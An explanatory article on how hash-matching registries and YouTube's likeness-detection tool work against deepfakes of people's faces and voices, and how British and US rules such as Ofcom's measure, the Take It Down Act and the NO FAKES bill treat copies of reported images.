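# Hash-matching registries against deepfakes of protected voices and faces

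## What a registry stores and how matching works

A hash-matching registry is a list of short codes that an online platform automatically compares with every new upload. Each code represents something that someone has asked the platform to find. Platforms have kept such lists since the 2000s to find copyrighted films and music, and later child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers and companies now want to use them against deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings of a real person generated or altered by software.

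Registries follow one of two designs. A list of known fakes stores codes for specific files that someone has already reported, and the platform blocks copies of them. An identity registry stores measurements of people's faces or voices, and the platform searches uploads for those people. YouTube runs a large identity registry, which it opened to creators in 2025 for faces only. On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company now also detects AI-simulated singing voices.

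Singers are an obvious target. In September 2026, "I'm Back", a track under Eminem's name, went viral on YouTube. *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026) described it as almost 12 minutes of AI mimicry. In a hypothetical case that shows the matching problem more fully, someone clones a singer's face and voice to make a video in which she recommends an online casino. Her manager reports the clip and the platform removes it. The next day it is back, with the edges of the picture trimmed. A week later, the same person uses the same software to make and upload a new clip with the same face and voice but a different script and background.

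The kind of code a registry uses determines what it would detect at each of these steps, and people loosely call three quite different kinds of code "hashes."

### The cryptographic hash

A cryptographic hash function reads the raw bits of a file and returns a code of fixed length, which is 128 bits for the old MD5 function. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code, and the new code doesn't show that the two files were nearly the same, so matching can't detect near copies. It is very fast, however. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) point out in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* that the first eight bits of an MD5 code are enough to rule out 99.6% of the other codes on a list.

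Exact matching is fast, but it is little help when people alter files as they share them. After the Christchurch terrorist attack of March 2019, people spread slightly modified versions of the material to get past this kind of blocking, according to Dalins and colleagues, who tested matching software for Australian police work. A file's bits can also change unintentionally, such as when someone converts a picture from JPEG to PNG or when a service recompresses uploads, as many do.

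A list of cryptographic hashes would stop the casino clip only if someone uploaded an identical file. The cropped version would get through, and so would even a re-saved copy.

### The perceptual hash

A perceptual hash is a code that describes how a picture looks, so near-copies get similar codes. The open-source library pHash includes a well-known example whose steps are simple enough to follow by hand.

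The program reduces the picture to brightness values, blurs it a little and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which an original and a compressed copy look much alike. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid of brightness values as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad (light on the left, dark on the right) and some are fine, like narrow stripes, and each gets a number for how strongly it is present. The program keeps the numbers for 64 broad patterns, because resizing and compression mostly disturb the fine ones. It finds the median of these numbers and creates a 64-bit hash by writing a 1 for every number at or above the median and a 0 for every number below it. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions at which their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance.

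Here is the last part of the process with eight numbers in place of 64. The figures are invented.

| Picture | Eight pattern strengths | Median | Code | Bits that differ from the reported picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported picture | 42, −7, 18, 3, −25, 11, −2, 6 | 4.5 | 10100101 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 41, −6, 17, 5, −24, 10, −2, 4 | 4.5 | 10110100 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 28, −5, 2, 20, −14, 15, 7, −9 | 4.5 | 10010110 | 4 |

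Compression changed nearly every number slightly, but only the two closest to the median (3 and 6) crossed it. The unrelated picture differs in four of the eight bits, the average you would get by tossing a coin for each bit. A rule that counts two or fewer differing bits as a match therefore separates the copy from the unrelated picture in this example. Eight bits would be far too few in practice, because the median always splits them evenly, which leaves only 70 possible codes for all pictures.

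PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019 (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*), uses much the same method with a 16 by 16 block of patterns, which produces 256 bits. It also gives each picture a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture yields a code of little use. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits. Dalins and colleagues report the recommended threshold for a confident match as 30 differing bits or fewer, while the software directory pkg.go.dev reproduces the official recommendation as 31 or fewer. The two rules give the same answer for pictures of decent quality, because the codes of such pictures each contain 128 ones and so can only differ in an even number of bits.

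A threshold of 30 is less safe than it would be if the 256 bits were independent coin tosses. In that case, the distance between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 8, and 30 would lie about twelve standard deviations below the average. But Dalins and colleagues found that some bits tended to take the same value across a whole collection. They suggest this is because some genres repeat a layout, such as head and shoulders against a flat background, which is also the layout of a clip of a singer talking to the camera. With another perceptual hash, Apple's NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found unaltered photographs of different people's faces that shared exactly the same code.

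Cropping causes the opposite problem. Every bit describes a pattern that runs across the whole frame, so trimming the edges shifts and stretches everything. When Dalins and colleagues cropped police images, removing less than 5% of the picture pushed PDQ past its threshold. A looser threshold would not solve this. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe removing duplicates from a huge collection of images. They explain that flips and crops can move a pHash code as far from the original as an unrelated picture's code, so no cut-off reliably tells the two apart.

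Facebook's companion tool for video, TMK+PDQF, samples a clip at 15 frames a second, describes each frame much as PDQ would, and averages the descriptions over various periods to make one fingerprint for the whole clip. Like PDQ, it is weak against cropping. In the police tests, cropping away more than a fifth of the picture made detection unlikely. Averaging also works poorly when material is added. When Dalins and colleagues put a five-second title screen in front of each video, most of the results fell below the threshold. Another method, vPDQ, skips the averaging and counts the share of frames with a close PDQ match.

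Some audio fingerprints record the prominent peaks in a recording, and others record how its energy is spread across frequency bands. Either kind identifies a particular recording rather than a voice, which the phrase "hashing a voice" can obscure. If a singer performs another song, or a clone of her voice reads another script, the new audio has a different fingerprint, and the old one doesn't help find it.

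Some fingerprints can match cropped images. Aubin and colleagues used SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copies, which turns a picture into a list of 512 numbers. The closer two lists are, the likelier it is that one picture derives from the other. Above a similarity of 0.75 (the maximum is 1), they found crops, flips, colour shifts and watermarked versions of the same image. Below it, they found related but distinct pictures, such as different frames from one series. Whether a list of known fakes catches the cropped casino clip therefore depends on which fingerprint the operator chose. The clip with the new script doesn't copy any of the known fakes, so a copy detector that is working properly should not match it.

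### The biometric template

To find the new clip, a platform needs a code for the singer herself. A biometric template is a list of numbers, or embedding, that describes a face or a voice. A neural network produces it in much the same way as SSCD produces its 512 numbers for a picture, but the training is different. Developers show a face network many photographs of many people and adjust it until photographs of the same person give lists that are close together, whatever the lighting, haircut or background, and photographs of different people give lists that are far apart.

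The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the singer's template is (0.6, 0.8) and a frame of the casino clip gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. A stranger whose face gives (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. (The sum is this simple because the squares in each list add up to 1.) With a threshold of, say, 0.5, the clip matches and the stranger does not. The version with the new script also matches, because the calculation doesn't use the words. A convincing fake tends to score high because it looks like her.

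According to YouTube's help page, a creator enrolls by submitting a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube builds the template from the selfie and from images of the creator's face in their own uploads. The system then searches each newly uploaded video once, which would seem to leave out videos uploaded before the creator enrolled. To find an enrolled face, it has to detect every face in the video, including children's. YouTube states that it immediately discards the data for faces that match nobody on the register. The help page gives no similarity score or threshold.

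Voice matching works on the same principle. Training on many speakers teaches the network to ignore the words in a stretch of audio and keep what stays constant about the speaker, such as timbre, range and pronunciation. Singing over a backing track is harder to process than clean speech, which may be why YouTube came to it last. In September 2026, Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice as a layer that YouTube had added to make likeness matches more accurate. YouTube added detection of imitated singing in December.

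### Thresholds and errors

Comparing perceptual hashes or biometric templates gives a degree of similarity, and somebody has to set the threshold for how similar two items must be to count as a match. The system can then match unrelated items, which is a false match, or fail to match items it should have, which is a missed match. The false match rate is the share of all comparisons between unrelated items that the system wrongly calls a match. Precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, matters most to the people whose uploads get flagged.

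In a hypothetical example, a platform compares a singer's face template with 100 videos that show her likeness and 10,000 that do not.

| Similarity needed for a match | Her videos found | Other videos flagged | Missed matches | False match rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 1 | 40% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 400 | 3% | 4% | 20% |

Lowering the bar finds more of her videos and sweeps in more strangers. It has to, because the two groups of scores overlap. A dark, half-turned view of the singer may score 0.4, and so may a well-lit stranger who resembles her, and no cut-off can accept one and refuse the other. Only a better code would separate them. (With PDQ the dial turns the other way, since its threshold is a maximum distance: raising it from 30 to 60 makes the system more permissive.)

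In the middle row, a false match rate of 0.15% makes 15 of the 100 flagged videos wrong, because innocent videos far outnumber the rest. If a company publishes only its false match rate, the public learns little about how many of its flags are correct. The rate is also usually per comparison, and each upload is compared with every entry in the registry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) puts the rate needed by a service holding millions of items at one in ten million or lower.

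Their benchmark also shows a sensible way to choose the threshold. They took files known to be absent from the registry, used the scores from half of them to set the cut-off at the error rate they were willing to accept, and checked the result on the other half. The method works to the extent that the test files resemble real uploads. A threshold tuned on holiday photos may do worse on a platform where most uploads are videos of people talking to the camera.

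How strict the matching threshold should be depends on what happens after a match. If a singer only gets a list of videos to review, a loose threshold takes up some of her time. If the platform blocks uploads immediately, each false match wrongly blocks someone's upload. YouTube's system can now block matches of an enrolled face, according to Rijo (2026) in *Likeness detection*. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that fingerprints cannot support high-confidence statements about where a file came from, though they remain useful to an investigator who checks the results by hand. This finding does not rule out registries, because stopping copies of a clip is less demanding than proving a file's origin to the public, but it does count against treating a match as proof.

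### "Is this that file?" and "Is this that person?"

Matching an upload against a list of known fakes therefore tests whether it is a copy of a particular file, while matching it against an identity registry tests whether a particular person appears, or seems to appear, in it.

The list cannot match the casino clip until the manager reports it, because it has no entry for the clip. After that, it stops identical copies whatever code it uses, and it stops the cropped copy if its fingerprint tolerates crops. The clip with the new script passes until somebody reports it too. An identity registry could have flagged the original clip on the day it appeared, before any report, and would have a fair chance of catching the cropped and rescripted versions, but only if the singer had enrolled and enough of her face or voice came through.

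The main systems in operation fall on both sides of this line, most of them on the side of files:

- PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is a perceptual hash (the code, strictly, rather than the list) that hundreds of companies use to find known images of child sexual abuse.
- StopNCII, a service for people whose intimate images others share or threaten to share, passes codes for those images to participating platforms; according to its website, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the Revenge Porn Helpline runs it as part of the charity SWGfL.
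- GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, lets companies share codes for terrorist propaganda, so that when Facebook removes a video, smaller services can find it as well.
- Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploads on behalf of the rights holders.
- Likeness detection, also YouTube's, is the identity registry among them; YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* presents it as a counterpart to Content ID for a person's likeness.

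Neither question covers whether the material is synthetic, whether the person agreed to it, or whether it breaks any law. Genuine interviews and fakes produce the same kind of code. If a politician reports an embarrassing but real recording as a deepfake and a moderator believes the claim, the list will block the recording just as it blocks the casino clip. A news programme that shows the casino clip full-screen to debunk it may also match.

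Identity registries run into this even more often, because real footage of the singer resembles her at least as well as the clone does. YouTube's help page warns enrolled creators that the results may include their actual faces, for instance in short clips of their own videos uploaded by other channels, although its announcement describes the tool as looking for a person's likeness in AI-generated content. A template cannot show whether the singer licensed a digital double for an advertisement, or whether an impressionist's sketch counts as satire. On YouTube, people have made those judgements after the match. The enrolled person reviews the video and can request its removal, but *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (Axios, 2026) reports that YouTube may refuse, since it allows parody and satire.

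## The case for listing known fakes

Supporters of listing known fakes accept that a list can't help the singer until somebody reports the casino clip. They worry that when other people repost the clip, she has to find and report every copy herself.

The leading supporters are SWGfL, the British charity behind StopNCII; Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency; and US senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, who are promoting the NO FAKES bill. SWGfL, Ofcom and the FTC deal here with intimate images, real or synthetic, while the senators want to cover any realistic imitation of a person's face or voice. Between them, they argue that a victim should have to report a fake only once, that hashing lets her do so without showing anyone the picture, and that a list of specific files does not affect everybody else's uploads.

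### Reporting once

The best evidence for the first claim comes from SWGfL's Revenge Porn Helpline, whose staff ask websites to take down intimate images on behalf of the people in them. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, counts 20,841 images that staff reported for people who got in touch that year. SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 15,518. The largest group, 26.8%, was on general pornography sites. Mortimer takes this as a sign that the same images spread from site to site and need reporting again each time.

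The helpline reported an average of about 11 images for each woman who contacted it. If each of the 11 images is on four sites, there are 44 copies to report, and 11 more whenever someone posts the set somewhere new. If all the sites shared a list, she would submit 11 hashes.

Websites removed 94% of the images that the helpline reported, so most of them cooperate when a specialist asks. That figure doesn't measure whether the images stayed down, which is what a list is supposed to ensure. It also covers only people who had help. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes victims tracking their images across numerous platforms, some of which don't act even after repeated reports. According to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, ministers committed in February 2026 to a system in which victims report an image only once.

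Supporters also point to the lists that platforms already share to combat child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The UK government wants companies to treat intimate image abuse just as severely. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, describes mandatory matching as a move towards prevention, "rather than only responding once the damage is already done".

### How StopNCII works

British regulators hold up StopNCII, which SWGfL developed with Meta, as the model. It accepts only images of adults who are nude, in their underwear or in a sexual situation, so the casino clip wouldn't qualify. Synthetic images of that kind do qualify, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. Suppose someone makes a fake nude photograph of the singer, sends it to her and threatens to post it.

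A victim selects the file on StopNCII's website, and software computes a hash on her own phone or computer. Photographs get a perceptual hash, PDQ or PhotoDNA. Videos get an MD5 hash, which won't match a re-saved copy. Her device sends StopNCII only the hash, so she can then delete the picture.

She receives a case number and a PIN. StopNCII doesn't ask for her name, phone number or email address. She can choose to give an email address to receive the case number, and a separate system deletes the address after three days. Server logs keep IP addresses for up to 30 days without linking them to cases. Because StopNCII collects so little, nobody can recover a lost PIN, and without it she can't check or withdraw her case.

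StopNCII adds the hash to its bank and sends it to participating companies, including any that join later. The companies do the matching themselves. Reddit, for example, says in SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect Over 1,000,000 Images Online* that it regularly copies the hashes into an internal database and scans new uploads against them.

The platform also decides what to do about a match, and StopNCII can't remove anything itself. One FAQ answer says matching images are removed, but other answers and *How StopNCII.org Works* say the platform first checks the upload against its own policy on intimate images. The singer can follow her case on a dashboard and withdraw it at any time, but platforms reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies against a hash they have already received.

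The privacy argument holds up fairly well. A victim doesn't have to send a company a naked picture of herself to stop strangers from seeing it. If someone uploads the picture, a moderator may look at it, but by then the platform already has it. The singer gives up much less than she would by enrolling in YouTube's identity registry. But because nobody at StopNCII sees the picture, the platforms have to check that it shows what she says it shows.

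UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) gives the latest figures, from November 2025, of 2 million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and over 785,000 cases, or two to three images per case. SWGfL named 14 partners in 2024, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, Pornhub, OnlyFans and Bing. Bluesky and two others joined in 2025, making 17 if none left. Google said in September 2025 that it also planned to work with StopNCII, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025).

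These numbers show demand for the service but not how well it works, because neither announcement gives the number of uploads that platforms blocked. The 94% removal rate that SWGfL often cites is for the helpline's manual reports, so it doesn't measure blocked uploads either. The closest evidence is Reddit's statement that StopNCII matches have broadened what it detects, but Reddit gives no figure. Coverage is also incomplete. Telegram and X together accounted for more than 13% of the places where the helpline's clients found their images in 2025, and neither was among the 17 named partners.

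### Britain's matching rules

While StopNCII was the only system of its kind, joining it was voluntary, and many platforms stayed out. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that services with a significant risk of intimate image abuse use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom reasoned that matching already works for the companies that use it, and that generative AI is making the abuse more common.

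The rule is a measure in Ofcom's codes of practice, which set out how companies can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. The details are in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament on 1 June. Among services where users can share pictures or videos, the measure covers pornography services, file-sharing services and any service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users if the risk of intimate image abuse is high. It also covers large services if the risk is medium.

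These services should use perceptual hashing to check pictures and videos that users share publicly. They may use cryptographic hashing for video if their database doesn't support anything better, as is the case with StopNCII's, which uses MD5 codes. When a platform first introduces matching, it should also scan existing content within a reasonable time. It should check new uploads before other users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards.

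Ofcom treats a hash as verified if somebody established that the picture was intimate image abuse when its hash was added to the database. Hashes that victims make on their own devices seem to fall outside that definition, since nobody else has seen the picture. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform has to review it. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it trusts the system enough. It must also add hashes of new material it learns about, try to get wrong hashes removed, and review at least every six months whether its settings strike the right balance between catching copies and avoiding flags on innocent pictures. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) sets no fixed percentage of matches that a person should check.

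Ministers describe the target as the re-uploading of "known" images (Parallel Parliament, 2026, record of 1 June). The measure took effect on 30 September. Three weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement programme and warned companies that they could be fined up to 10% of global annual revenue for failing in their legal duties. A platform that declines to use hash matching has to prove that it curbs the spread of these images by other, equally effective means.

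The Crime and Policing Act now requires platforms to have systems designed to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours, along with any other content they identify as "the same, or substantially the same" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Senior executives could face criminal liability if their company defies an Ofcom enforcement decision on this requirement. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to match.

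Neither rule fully delivers the promise that a victim need report only once. The 48-hour duty binds only the platform that receives her report. Platforms have to share hashes for the report to count elsewhere, so ministers took powers to set up an official register. The Act requires ministers to designate a body, probably the Revenge Porn Helpline, to tell internet companies about non-consensual images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* explains that, after an evaluation, ministers may also require companies to send that body their hashes.

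The register would also help with sites that ignore every request. Internet access providers could block those images, but they say they aren't competent to judge whether the person depicted agreed to the sharing, and that net neutrality law also restricts them. Possessing an intimate picture of an adult isn't in itself illegal, unlike possessing child sexual abuse material. A trusted body that had verified the image could judge consent for the providers. This is a sensible solution, but it would give one organisation much more influence over what people in Britain can see.

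### The Take It Down Act

The US law is simpler and covers fewer copies. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare. The Act covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are images made or altered with software. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove the image and any "known identical copies", according to the FTC's advice to businesses (2026). Each violation can cost $53,088.

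The FTC began enforcing the law on 19 May 2026. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Discord and Apple. He argued in the agency's announcement that "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted" and that the law gives families recourse against exploitation and extortion (FTC, 2026).

The words "known" and "identical" limit what a platform has to do. A re-saved or cropped picture isn't identical to the original, at least on a strict reading, and a platform that never looks for copies will know of few of them. The FTC's description doesn't oblige companies to keep a hash and check later uploads against it, so a platform could remove every copy it knows about on time and still let the same picture back a week later. SWGfL therefore presents StopNCII as a complement to the Act, and a platform that used it would go further than the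 Act seems to require.

### The NO FAKES Act and its fingerprint

Neither the British rules nor the Take It Down Act would cover the casino clip, because the singer is clothed. They wouldn't cover the fake Eminem track either. Coons and Blackburn want to address both with the NO FAKES Act of 2026 (S. 4591), which would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Coons argued that people should control what others do with their voice and face, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Blackburn sees the bill as a critical part of a single national rulebook for AI.

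The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although several senators wanted changes to protect free speech. YouTube, TikTok and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' and broadcasters' union, back it.

The version that the committee sent to the full Senate, published on GovInfo, relies on a safe harbour, a set of steps that protect a platform from being sued if it takes them. The process starts when the person imitated, or someone entitled to act for them, sends the platform a notice that identifies the replica and where to find it. A record label can do this for a recording artist. The platform must then remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible, with no deadline in hours.

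Platforms that mainly offer user uploads to the public then have a staydown duty to remove any other public copy that matches the replica's "digital fingerprint" and was uploaded after they processed the notice. The singer would have to point out each copy that was already online. Music services that carry a lot of user-uploaded recordings have the same duty for those recordings. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage services have to deal only with the particular item or link in the notice.

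A platform that skips these steps breaks no separate rule, but it loses its protection. If found liable in court, it would owe $25,000 per work if it had made a good-faith effort to comply. Without such an effort, it would owe $5,000 for every copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work. If actual losses were higher, it would owe that amount instead. The bill also gives uploaders a way to object and penalizes knowingly false notices.

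The duty depends on the bill's definition of a fingerprint, which is an identifier "unique to a specific piece of material", so that it is "effectively certain" that no other piece will match by mistake. The platform can choose a cryptographic hash, something similar or any other method that meets this standard.

This definition rules out using a biometric template as the fingerprint, because the singer's face template also matches her genuine videos and so isn't unique to any one video. It also excludes perceptual matching with a loose threshold. Apple's NeuralHash would have trouble qualifying because it can give different faces identical codes. Supporters call the approach narrow because of these exclusions. The platform looks for a particular file, so it wouldn't flag the singer's genuine videos. The bill also imposes no general duty to monitor uploads.

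A perceptual hash with a strict threshold might qualify, but the definition leaves unclear whether a cropped clip is the same piece of material as the original. A cautious platform could avoid the question by using cryptographic hashes, which take little compute and plainly meet the standard. It would then miss every re-saved copy, but would face no legal consequence for them until somebody sent a new notice. A company like YouTube, which already fingerprints uploads for Content ID, could easily catch more of these copies. The bill allows this, and provides that voluntarily using a removal tool doesn't in itself show that a platform knew about a violation.

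If the bill became law, Eminem's label could report the fake song "I'm Back" once, and YouTube would have to remove later uploads that matched it. Each new fake song would need its own notice.

### What a list misses

The four sets of rules treat copies quite differently, even before anyone makes a new fake.

| Rule | Copies already online | Identical copies posted later | Re-saved or cropped copies |
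|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's matching measure | Those present when matching starts | Yes | Re-saved photos usually, crops unreliably, videos often not |
| UK 48-hour duty | If the platform identifies them | Unclear, since the 48 hours run from the report | If "substantially the same" and the platform identifies them |
| Take It Down Act | If identical and known | Only if known | Apparently not |
| S. 4591 (bill) | Only those in the notice | Yes | Depends on the platform's fingerprint |

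StopNCII's FAQ warns that a hash may miss a picture after someone crops it or adds a filter, and that the victim then has to hash the new version separately. Ofcom was therefore optimistic when it said in its May news release that matching catches "the same or similar versions" of an image. Matching also can't check most private messages. Ofcom's measure covers only public posts, and StopNCII doesn't work on encrypted services, yet private channels made up 19.6% of the places where the helpline's clients found their images.

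More seriously, no list of files can contain a picture that doesn't exist yet. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* points out that generative AI can quickly produce variants designed to get past databases of known images. Many victims also never report because they don't know the picture exists. The helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images in 2025, which Mortimer attributes to this lack of awareness rather than to the problem being small.

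A list of known fakes should do most against a fake that many people copy, such as a viral song or a clip that spreads from one site to the next. It should do least against a single determined person who posts something new each time. A good list can eventually cover a fixed set of stolen private photographs, but someone with an image generator can keep making new pictures, and may find this as easy as reposting old ones.

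## The case for enrolling people's faces and voices

The casino clips can vary in other ways, but the singer's face and voice must stay recognisable for people to believe it is her. Supporters of identity registries base their case on this, because a platform can use the face and voice to look for fakes that nobody has reported.

The most prominent supporters are YouTube and Creative Artists Agency (CAA), the Hollywood talent agency that helped YouTube develop its registry. Other agencies and Universal Music Group also back it. Supporters argue that the registry respects people's choices because enrolment is voluntary and the person enrolled decides what to do about each match.

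Performers' unions approach the subject through contract negotiations. AI was a major theme of the 2023 strike by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which wanted studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica. An actor can't refuse a replica she doesn't know about, so a right of consent is more useful if she has a way to find out that the replica exists.

People could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes of their face or voice. "What this new technology does is scale that protection," Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). Before likeness detection, people had to find the fakes themselves, and high-profile Americans complained that reporting them was cumbersome, according to The Star's *YouTube offers deepfake detection to Hollywood* (2026).

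Suppose the person behind the casino clip posts 50 versions in a month, each with a different script, and other people repost each one ten times. If YouTube had only a list, the singer's manager would have to find the 50 clips by hand, and the list would then catch the 500 reposts if its fingerprints still matched cropped copies. With only an identity registry, YouTube could find all 550 videos without the manager's help, but he would have to review 550 matches. With both, YouTube could use the registry to find new clips and the list to stop their copies.

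### From selfie to removal request

To use YouTube's likeness detection, the singer would open YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels, and agree to let YouTube search for her using biometric technology. YouTube then takes up to five days to verify her ID and selfie video, a check meant to stop an impostor from enrolling in her place. It asks separately whether it may use her face and voice templates to improve its detection models, and says she can refuse and still enrol.

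The system doesn't check older videos, as Rijo confirms, so people benefit most if they enrol before anyone has made a fake of them. This fits with a remark by Mary Ellen Coe, YouTube's chief business officer, who wanted public figures to "get ahead of this before something negative happens" (Tubefilter, *YouTube cozies up to Hollywood by sharing its deepfake detector with studios*, 2026). Even if they enrol early, the tool alerts them only after somebody has uploaded a fake.

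Possible matches go into a review queue. The singer, or her channel's managers and editors, can filter it by a video's views or a channel's subscribers, which helps them deal first with the clips that have reached the most people. For each video, they can ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules, file a copyright request if it reuses her own footage, or archive the match and leave the video online. If she asks for removal, YouTube fills in her legal name on the form, and its reviewers may see a still from her selfie video to help them recognise her. She can withdraw the request later.

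The reviewers decide whether the video comes down. To qualify for removal under YouTube's privacy guidelines, it must contain a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person. Reviewers also consider whether viewers can uniquely identify her, whether the uploader disclosed that the content was synthetic, and whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest. They also check whether it shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product. Nearly all of these factors favor removing the casino clip. A comedian's sketch with a crude cartoon of the singer would probably stay up. Genuine footage of her, which the tool also finds, doesn't qualify for removal under the privacy rules.

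She can leave at any time by turning the feature off. YouTube then deletes her selfie video and template, though it may take up to 24 hours to stop searching for her. If she leaves it on, YouTube keeps both for up to three years after she last signed in.

Supporters are right that this is voluntary for the person enrolling, but it is less so for everyone else whose face the system has to check. YouTube relies on consent to process enrolled people's data. For everyone else's, it relies on its "legitimate interests", a separate ground in data protection law.

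### Who can enrol

YouTube started with famous people. In December 2024 it announced its work with CAA in *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency* and planned early tests with actors and NBA and NFL athletes. By April 2025 it had named its first creator testers, including MrBeast, Mark Rober and Marques Brownlee.

On 21 October 2025 YouTube began opening the tool to members of the YouTube Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. MacRumors (2025) reported that YouTube first chose the creators who might have "the most immediate use" for it, and that all members would have access by January 2026.

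On 10 March 2026, YouTube extended likeness detection to a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. Axios reported that YouTube wouldn't tell reporters who was in the group or whether it included President Trump. On 21 April, YouTube opened the tool to actors, musicians and other entertainers, along with their agencies and management companies. According to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), they didn't need a YouTube channel, which matters for an actor who appears in many videos on the site but has never posted there.

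In May YouTube extended the tool to adults in general. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that the company would treat almost any eligible user as a creator. This weakens the complaint that identity registries protect only celebrities. A teacher whose students make a deepfake of her can now enrol on much the same terms as a film star, if she lives in a country where YouTube offers the tool.

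People under 18 can't enrol. The April expansion followed a wave of AI videos of dead celebrities such as Michael Jackson and Elvis Presley, but it seems dead people can't be enrolled either, because nobody can record a selfie video for them and YouTube describes no other route for an estate.

### Voices

YouTube now covers singing voices, and its plans for speaking voices are more modest. In September 2024 it promised technology to identify synthetic singing as part of Content ID, according to Nieman Lab. Diab announced the tool more than two years later, in December 2026. An artist or a representative can use it to request the removal of a matching track or leave the track up. YouTube has only started to roll the tool out, so it has no record yet. But it is aimed at songs like the fake Eminem track, which an earlier search by face could easily have missed.

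Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reported in October that YouTube would add voice detection later in the year to make its matches more accurate. His report, like Macdonald's, suggests that a speaking voice would help to confirm a face match, and neither describes a search for a speaking voice on its own. If it works that way, the system could still miss a fake recording of a candidate's phone call played over a blank screen, which is a kind of fake that officials and candidates have reason to fear. They can report one to YouTube by hand, but only after someone finds it.

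### How often people ask for removal

YouTube has said little about results, but it reports surprisingly few removals. In March 2026 it told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal in the past year. Most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", Hanif said. A month later, eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reported that YouTube had called the number of removals "very small". YouTube gave neither outlet a count, and both statements are hard to interpret without knowing how many people had enrolled or how many matches they saw.

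Supporters can reasonably take this as a sign of restraint, since critics of identity registries expect people to use them to remove anything unflattering, and the first users apparently didn't. But those users were mostly successful YouTubers, who may gain viewers when a fan edits them into a silly video. A political candidate doesn't benefit from a fake released in the week before an election. Most politicians and actors enrolled too late to be covered by Hanif's remarks in March.

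The low numbers might also mean that the tool misses fakes. YouTube still calls the feature experimental and asks creators to report videos it failed to find. I expect a tool with a strict threshold and a tool facing few harmful fakes to produce the same short list of removals, and YouTube has released nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

### Alert or block

When a registry finds a match, it can either alert the enrolled person and leave the video up until she acts, or block the upload without asking her.

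YouTube defends alerting people to matches instead of blocking the videos automatically. If Hanif is right that most matches are harmless, that is the best argument against automatic blocking. Suppose a singer gets 200 matches in a month and wants five of them removed. With alerts, she or her manager has to look at all 200 videos, but automatic blocking would also take down the 195 she would have left alone. Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, endorsed the same design when he praised a tool that helps artists "flag deceptive imitations" for removal.

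After an alert, the casino clip stays online while the singer sleeps and then while YouTube considers her request. That delay may be too long for a scam that reaches most of its victims on the first day.

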